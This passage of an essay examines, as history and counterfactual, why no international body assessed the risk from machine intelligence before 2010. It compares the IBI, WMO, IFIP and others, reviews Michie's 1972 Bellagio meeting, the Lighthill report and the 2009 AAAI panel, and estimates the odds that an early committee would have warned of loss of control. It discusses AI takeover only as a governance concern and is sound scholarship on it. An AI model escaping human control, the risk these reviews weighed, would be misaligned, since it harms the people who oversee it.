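In 1985 someone could have taken the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good to the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), but no known record shows that anyone did. The IBI had 43 member governments, a secretariat in Rome and the power to commission studies.

### The possible hosts in 1985

| What a host supplies | WMO | UNEP | ICSU | IFIP | IBI |
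|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Nearly every country | A council of 58 governments | None; academies and scientific unions | None; one computing society or academy per country | 43, without the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or Japan |
| Money and staff | Dues from governments; staff in Geneva | UN programme; paid for the research behind Villach | Small; academies and foundations paid for its big studies | Dues, conference surpluses and royalties; volunteers | Dues, mostly from France, Italy and Spain; staff in Rome |
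| Shared measurements | World Weather Watch | Monitoring of the environment | Research programmes with WMO | A common vocabulary for computing | Surveys on data crossing borders |
| Authority to commission assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, through SCOPE | Could set up committees, but had none on AI | Yes |
| Route to an assembly of states | World Meteorological Congress | Its council and the General Assembly | Only through partners | None | Its own general assembly |

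On paper, the IBI lacked only a measurement network. UNEP had an explicit mandate for the "ongoing assessment" of the global environment, according to *Origin and Design*. The IBI's mandate was also broad enough, but the countries that built the most powerful computers were not members, and the United States would work with the IBI only through UNESCO.

IFIP had members from both superpowers, but its founders chose not to admit governments as members. Auerbach (1985), in *Recollections of the Founding President*, recalls that they made this choice "without much debate". He knew that governments worked slowly and that many Americans disliked the idea of another UN-type organisation. The founders accepted that money would be harder to find. IFIP's first annual budget was $2,200, less than a hundredth of WMO's in the early 1950s. Auerbach still thought the decision "superbly correct", and it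 probably was correct for the purpose of running conferences.

### Four cases for testing the explanations

Researchers who compare climate and AI institutions mostly do so to design a future body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart and the ozone panel as possible models. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues draw the lesson from climate change that countries need a shared understanding of the science before they can act together. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving that leadership role to a machine-learning conference that, like IFIP, has no member governments.

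The six explanations for why no such body existed earlier are inferences from the history of the organisations, not findings from these papers.

Each explanation names an obstacle that kept governments from assessing machine intelligence. Governments did take up four other risks that can serve as tests:

- nuclear winter, which the UN studied in 1988;
- damage to the ozone layer, the subject of the Vienna Convention of 1985;
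- data crossing borders, the subject of IBI conferences in 1980 and 1984;
- AI itself, from the Bletchley summit of 2023 to the UN panel of 2025.

If the same obstacle was present in one of these cases and governments went ahead anyway, the explanation fails that case.

### Forecasters needed foreign data

Weather crosses borders, so every forecaster depends on readings from elsewhere. In June 1944 the Germans expected bad weather to prevent a landing in Normandy, but Allied meteorologists, who had better data from farther west, spotted a break in the storms, as the American Institute of Physics recounts. After the war, governments had good reason to pay for a permanent exchange of weather data.

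Computing gave countries no such reason to cooperate. Some of the academics who helped plan IFIP doubted that it needed to exist for more than ten years. According to Auerbach, they thought computing, unlike astronomy or geology, was not a continuing science in which countries had to cooperate. They wanted a computer for their own problems, and a mathematician who had one could work for years without data from other countries.

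This also fits Ruggie's idea of a regime, a set of commitments that states have accepted. The American Institute of Physics says WMO succeeded because it linked existing national weather services. Governments had no comparable national computing services to link.

By the 1980s, computing crossed borders. In his foreword to the North South Roundtable's book, Maurice Strong mentions one network linking more than 500 banks and another linking more than 200 airlines. Governments responded by meeting about data flows, the part of computing that crossed borders, which supports the cross-border explanation. Smoke from a nuclear war and gases that damage the ozone layer would also spread between countries, so those cases do not count against it.

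Governments created the UN panel on AI even though a country can train an AI model without daily readings from its neighbours, so they do not have to need each other's data to create such a body. That need also cannot explain why WMO took up climate risk when it did, because WMO's members had exchanged weather data for 23 years before the General Assembly asked it to study climate change.

### States ran the weather services

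A government official ran each country's weather service and, like Robert White, had a voice both at home and at WMO. By contrast, firms, universities and defence agencies ran computing. From the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the American work on AI. In the early 1980s Japan, Britain and the United States each started a large national programme in advanced computing, partly to keep up with the others. The officials in charge wanted better machines sooner and had little reason to discuss the dangers with their competitors.

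Ozone is a weak counterexample. Private companies made the CFCs, but national weather services helped to measure the ozone layer, so governments had their own specialists. The stronger counterexamples are three other risks that governments took up: those from nuclear weapons, which armed forces controlled; from private data networks, which banks and airlines used; and from the leading AI systems, which companies build.

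Who owns the technology probably matters more for what a host can find out. A weather service has much less to gain from misreporting temperatures than an AI developer has from misreporting its systems' risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop whose participants saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present those risks conservatively.

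### Climate scientists had something to calculate

By 1985 scientists had a physical mechanism for greenhouse warming, 27 years of carbon dioxide measurements and a range for the likely temperature rise. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not exist. His argument had clear steps, but nobody could estimate how much better a machine designed by another machine would be, or how long the next one would take. An expert committee would have had little to review except the argument itself.

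International bodies took up nuclear winter even though nobody had ever observed one, so a risk does not need a measured trend to get their attention. The ozone convention supports the same conclusion, since governments signed it in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In both cases, though, scientists could calculate what smoke or chlorine would do to the atmosphere.

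The explanation must therefore be narrowed to say that experts need either a mechanism they can calculate or an existing system they can examine. Data networks met that condition in 1980. AI met it by 2023, when researchers could test the systems but still could not calculate the chance of losing control of them. The AI case is weaker evidence than the others because it meets only the looser condition.

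*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a related argument that contrasts today's disagreement about AI risk with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. The response was less unified than this suggests, since the United States and the Soviet Union soon failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons, but the bombing had already proved that such weapons were possible.

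Governments had both a mechanism and a trend for carbon dioxide in 1979 but did not ask for an intergovernmental assessment until 1987, so a mechanism and a trend alone were not enough to prompt one.

### Few experts gave the warning

Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and neither left a group of colleagues to carry on the warning. Some experts rejected it outright, including Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence. In a refutation published in *Science* in 1960, Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have instructed it to do. Officials doubted AI's progress. In the early 1970s a British research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and he concluded that it had delivered far less than its supporters had promised. British funding for AI then fell sharply, and it would have been hard to persuade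 the same officials that AI might become too powerful.

Concern about machine intelligence was fairly common among the people best placed to judge the risk, but they did not organise around it. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

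Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities helps explain why that mattered. He says such a community shares values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. The climate scientists around Bolin had all of these by 1985. Computer scientists who worried about machine intelligence had no agreed way to test the danger and no shared policy aim.

AI researchers were well organised for other purposes. When IFIP set up its AI committee in 1989, the field already had its own journals, conferences and transnational organisations, according to IFIP TC12's *Brief History*. The committee originally aimed to promote AI research and exchange with other branches of computing.

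A community concerned with AI risk formed much later. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces it to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible), the long-term future and threats to human survival. They built the community partly through web forums and career advice. Bolin's network, by contrast, had grown up in government-funded research programmes, so officials already knew many of its members. In *Existential Risk*, Kalish argues that the AI safety movement had many features of an epistemic community between 2015 and 2024, but that competition between the great powers limited its influence in the United States and China. The two networks' different origins may also help to explain that limited influence.

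The number of people who first give a warning seems to matter little. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, raised the alarm about CFCs in 1974, and Crutzen and Birks started the work on nuclear winter. In both cases, other specialists could check the claim and took it seriously. With AI, the change came in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Bletchley summit followed that November.

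Data flows are a weak test here, because governments did not need a scientific warning to notice that their citizens' records were leaving the country.

### Computers were a strategic asset

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. The restricted goods included computers, which could help design weapons and break codes. CoCom lasted until 1994, throughout the period in which the IBI might have studied machine intelligence. Governments that restricted computer sales to their rivals were unlikely to discuss openly with them what the most advanced computers might become.

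Export controls even affected meteorology. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell the Soviet Union a large computer, the Cyber 76, which the Soviets said they wanted for weather forecasting. But Soviet forecasters kept receiving American weather data. Although the data also had military uses, the American Institute of Physics calls the World Weather Watch "scarcely impeded by the Cold War". American officials had promoted scientific exchange since the 1940s partly because of their rivalry with the Soviet Union, as they thought exchange would spread democratic habits.

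Soviet and American computer scientists also cooperated through IFIP. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the American member society each agreed to pay it $1,000 a year, more than any other member. At a planning meeting in June 1959, a Polish observer asked that countries with a veto in the UN Security Council also have one in the federation. During the coffee break, Auerbach convinced the Soviet academician A. A. Dorodnicyn that the federation would not be a UN-type body, which helped settle the matter. Dorodnicyn became a vice-president and later president of IFIP.

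Export controls stopped sales of computers but not international discussion of them. France belonged to CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls, but also sat with Cuba in the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) while the bureau studied data flows. Nuclear weapons were more secret than computers, yet a scientist from an American weapons laboratory worked with Soviet colleagues on nuclear winter. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later both countries signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety.

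### The IBI's members wanted computers

Most of the IBI's members had joined to get help with computing. Judging by Strong's foreword to the North South Roundtable's book, governments in the mid-1980s worried about privacy, dependence on equipment in other countries, and who owned the technology. Developing countries also feared for their cultures and their independence. To such governments, a report on the dangers of very powerful computers might have looked like an excuse for rich countries to keep the machines to themselves.

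The IBI's work on data flows is consistent with this, because it concerned a risk to its members' independence. But people who want a technology can support a study of its dangers. Developing countries wanted refrigerators, many of which used CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol gave these countries ten extra years to comply.

The UN panel on AI is an even closer parallel. Developing countries wanted more access to AI, but their negotiating bloc also wanted a larger part in choosing the panel's experts. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks, which helped. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Pouget and Dennis's recommendation to cover both so that as many countries as possible would take part. The IBI could have offered its members the same combination.

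This explanation also applies only to the IBI. It does not explain why no one asked ICSU, which had run the study of nuclear winter and had no member governments to object.

### Ranking the explanations

| Explanation | Nuclear winter | Ozone | Data flows | AI since 2023 | Cases survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists had something to calculate | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, in a looser form | 4 |
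| Few experts gave the warning, and the field did not take it up | Survives | Survives | No real test | Survives | 3 |
| Forecasters needed foreign data | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails | 3 |
| The IBI's members wanted access | No real test | Fails | Survives | Fails | 1 |
| States ran the weather services | Fails | Survives | Fails | Fails | 1 |
| Computers were a strategic asset | Fails | No real test | Fails | Fails | 0 |

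Of the two explanations that each fit three cases, the one about experts is slightly stronger because no case contradicts it. But four cases are few, and several of the judgments could reasonably go the other way.

Computer scientists could not examine the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good described, so those who took the danger seriously had no evidence to convince the rest. This is the most likely reason nobody asked for an assessment. Weather forecasting's need for data from other countries better explains why computing had no organisation as strong as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Governments kept paying for WMO between crises because they wanted daily weather forecasts, whereas France and Spain could leave the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) without losing anything they used every day.

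## Would such a host have advanced the concern before 2010?

Suppose UNESCO, the IBI and ICSU had set up a joint committee on machine intelligence around 1975, just after the IBI took its new name. The committee would have reviewed the research every five to seven years and sent its findings to the member governments of UNESCO and the IBI. By 2010 it would have published between five and seven reports.

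Those reports could have advanced the concern about loss of control only if someone asked the committee about it, the experts judged the risk serious, governments received the finding, and action followed. AI researchers discussed the danger in 1972, and experts reviewed the field for a British research council that year and for a scientific society in 2008–09. These discussions and reviews can't prove what the committee's members would have said, but they give a fair idea.

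### Who would have raised it

Ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni in Bellagio from 11 to 15 June 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work. Climate experts later proposed their limits on warming in the same Italian town. Donald Michie of Edinburgh organised the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, according to archival research in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023). Michie chose Good's chapter on ultraintelligent machines as one of the conference papers and gave the participants a questionnaire that covered the risk of an ultimate "take-over".

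They feared that people would lose control of systems too complex to understand, that political megalomaniacs would use AI, and that countries would compete ruthlessly to develop it. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) gave the example of linked computer networks running a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic and police. The residents might come to depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested auditing programs and writing other programs to help people understand them.

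The group named these dangers but did not call for action, and signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, whose 1956 Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, thought it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls such claims disingenuous, because the researchers were speculating freely and had funding to protect. There was also a better reason to wait. Nobody knew how to build such a machine, so reliable safeguards for it could not yet be designed.

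Michie wanted to continue, so he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study. He tried to bring the group together again in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. A committee with a budget and regular meetings would have solved both problems.

Governments would also have helped set the agenda, and most of the IBI's members wanted training and national computing plans. Loss of control would probably have filled a few pages of a long report on jobs, education and development. It had perhaps a three in four chance of getting at least that much attention.

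### The Lighthill review

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had worked on aircraft. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

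Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work:

- advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters;
- computer models of the brain and nervous system;
- "building robots", which included programs that played chess or solved puzzles, and which was supposed to connect the other two.

He thought automation and brain research had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped, and that the work on robots had largely failed. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge. Ten facts can form about a thousand groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. A program that worked with toy blocks on a table might therefore be useless in an ordinary room.

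Scientists had written to Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared their letters with earlier failed predictions and was not persuaded. He also refused to consider anything beyond the end of the century because he thought it too uncertain to mention. A committee following that rule could hardly have assessed the warnings of Turing or Good. The climate experts of 1979 could look ahead to the middle of the next century because their models reached that far.

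Two remarks in the volume come close to a warning, but neither man pursued the point. Lighthill noted that it would always be hard to establish that a planning program's decisions were acceptable. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the scientists who replied, feared that automation without an understanding of human thought would "inflict multiple injuries on human society".

The survey badly damaged British AI. According to a later note published with it, the academic establishment and the research council lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982. Lighthill, who was defending his own work, claimed that year that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish.

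The review was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society (2025) describes as quite strong. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their views. An international committee would have found it harder to ignore the Americans, but three sponsors would have tried to steer it.

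Lighthill's scepticism was right for the 25 years he considered. In 1997, at the end of that period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it relied on fast calculation and human chess knowledge, much as he had described. Nobody had built a general-purpose intelligence by then. A committee that repeated his conclusions would have looked reliable for decades.

The review may also have made researchers less willing to talk about danger. Scientists who have to convince a research council that their machines will work have little reason to warn it that the machines may become too capable. Michie first called his meeting in Bellagio "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker" and planned it around threats. By the time it met, he knew that Lighthill was about to recommend moving money away from work like his. The title had become "The Social Implications of Machine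 Intelligence Research", and the agenda included benefits. Powell thinks the threat to Michie's funding influenced the change.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, carried out the review closest to what the committee would have done. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They were mostly prominent AI researchers.

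One group studied the pace of AI research and fears about control, another dealt with shorter-term problems, and a third with ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. But the biologists had recently halted some experiments and needed answers urgently, whereas many AI researchers thought their field was moving disappointingly slowly.

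*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel had reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, which Good had described in 1965. Overall, its members were equally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control. The group on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

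The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely each version was. The panel took some other risks seriously without waiting for evidence. It recommended working on defences against malicious software that used AI to learn about its victims, although the chairs knew of nobody who had made such software yet.

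Six panellists presented the findings at a conference in Pasadena that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The chairs published only an interim report in August, and a book reprinted it in 2012. According to a comment printed with the reprint in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), the subject, unlike climate change, did not need anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would get involved anyway.

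Selman recalled in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), that the panel's members had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds. He gave several reasons, but the main one was that machine perception had finally started to work.

### Would the committee have been more worried?

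The best reason to think such a host would have advanced the concern before 2010 is Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, in which about half of those who answered the question about a takeover thought the risk more than negligible. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the respondents split into three groups of similar size, which expected machines to match human intelligence in about 20 years, in about 50 years, or later.

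But the poll is weak evidence. Michie did not explain how the 67 were chosen or how many of them answered the question about a takeover. Most respondents also expected AI to enrich human culture. And ticking "substantial" on a questionnaire is easier than signing a report for governments. The researchers at Villa Serbelloni, for example, discussed the dangers frankly and then signed a noncommittal conclusion.

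Lighthill and the AAAI panel, working 36 years apart, were both sceptical. There was probably at most a one-in-ten chance that the committee would have agreed before 2010 that loss of control was a serious risk. It might well have recorded a disagreement instead, as Bengio's team now does, and that record would have been useful.

### Getting the findings to governments

This part would have been formally easy, since UNESCO and the IBI each had an assembly of member states. But the United States never joined the IBI, and it was outside UNESCO from the end of 1984 until 2003. If the committee had reported every five years from 1980, four of its seven reports would have appeared while the United States, which had the largest computer industry, belonged to neither body. ICSU could have sent the reports to American scientists through its member academies, but the American government was not a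 member.

Governments that did belong might have used the committee to argue about sovereignty and dependence, as they did with the IBI's work on cross-border data flows. A chapter on machine intelligence would also have raised the question of who owned the machines.

The committee would also have lost a sponsor when the IBI closed in 1988. UNESCO might have kept the committee going, though it was short of money after the United States withdrew. Overall, a serious warning would have had perhaps a two in three chance of reaching the governments that mattered.

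### What a host could have paid for

Only a few small groups worked on the risk in the 2000s. The best known were the Singularity Institute, which started in the United States in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The Oxford institute also studied other threats to human survival. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Two of the paper's six authors belonged to the institute, three were visiting fellows and one listed no affiliation. The author list doesn't show how many people worked on the risk, but for comparison, SCOPE had recruited about 300 scientists to study nuclear winter.

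A small regular grant would have made a real difference to groups of this size. Michie had asked for only £4,000. Official interest would also have helped the researchers' reputations. If an international committee had listed loss of control as an open question, a young computer scientist could have studied it without seeming to take science fiction too seriously. Even the sceptical AAAI panel recommended related research, so funders might have supported the work without being alarmed about the risk.

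A committee could have repeated Michie's poll for each report. By 2010, governments would have had several decades of expert opinion on the same questions, and when opinion began to shift as Selman described, they could have seen it soon afterward. Climate scientists had learned from Keeling how valuable a long record is, although a poll measures what experts believe rather than the danger.

Some of the research would not have lasted. In the 1970s most AI researchers wrote explicit rules and symbols into their programs, whereas today's systems use neural networks, which learn from examples. Powell points out that many of the harms the Bellagio group predicted came about through methods its members had not considered. Techniques for auditing hand-written rules might have been little use for neural networks, but work on Wiener's problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose would still have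 been relevant.

Such a host might also have trained officials, as Jean Ripert credited the IPCC with doing for the climate negotiations. No such officials existed for AI in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made the new systems' abilities obvious to the public. Bengio's interim report appeared 18 months later, and the General Assembly established its panel within three years of the release. Trained officials might have asked better questions at Bletchley and could have shortened this response, but by less than three years.

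If governments had received a serious warning from the committee, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that they would have funded lasting research or kept a group of specialists in place.

### The danger of an official all-clear

A committee could also have set the concern back. If it had reached the AAAI panel's conclusion five times between 1980 and 2010, with the authority of UNESCO and the scientific unions, the Singularity Institute would have had to explain why the world's experts had been wrong every time. Officials could have cited the latest report to turn down grant applications.

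One standing study did reassure people. The AAAI panel led to a long-term programme at Stanford University, as Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. In 2016 the programme's first study panel found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, according to Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. This finding was carefully limited to imminent threats, and it may well have been correct. But many readers probably remembered the reassurance better than the limit, and seven years later governments at Bletchley signed a declaration about catastrophic harm.

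Experience with climate suggests that a host alone would not have made experts more worried. The World Climate Programme existed from 1979, but scientists did not press governments to act until their findings changed in 1985. Agrawala notes that once the experts agreed, the climate organisations replaced the AGGG with a better arrangement unusually quickly. The host helped governments respond to findings that scientists had already made.

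### The step that matters most

Multiplying the four rough estimates gives the chance that the committee would have issued a serious warning before 2010 and that something lasting would have followed:

3/4 × 1/10 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/60

These are judgements, not measurements, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They still help show which step matters most. The table gives the result if one step had been certain and the others unchanged.

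| Step made certain | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| The committee considers loss of control | 1 in 45 |
| Its experts judge the risk serious | 1 in 6 |
| Governments receive the warning | 1 in 40 |
| Something lasting follows | 1 in 20 |

The answer therefore depends most on the experts' judgement. Someone who trusts Michie's poll more than the two reviews might put that step at 1 in 3, which would raise the overall chance to about 1 in 18. The calculation leaves out the smaller benefits of a sceptical report, such as a record of disagreement and some money for research. It also leaves out the harm from repeated reassurance, which could easily have been just as large.

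A committee could have raised the question every few years, but before 2010 it would have had no working system to show doubters. Many AI researchers changed their minds when machines began to recognise objects in images, and a committee in Paris or Rome could have done little to make that happen sooner.
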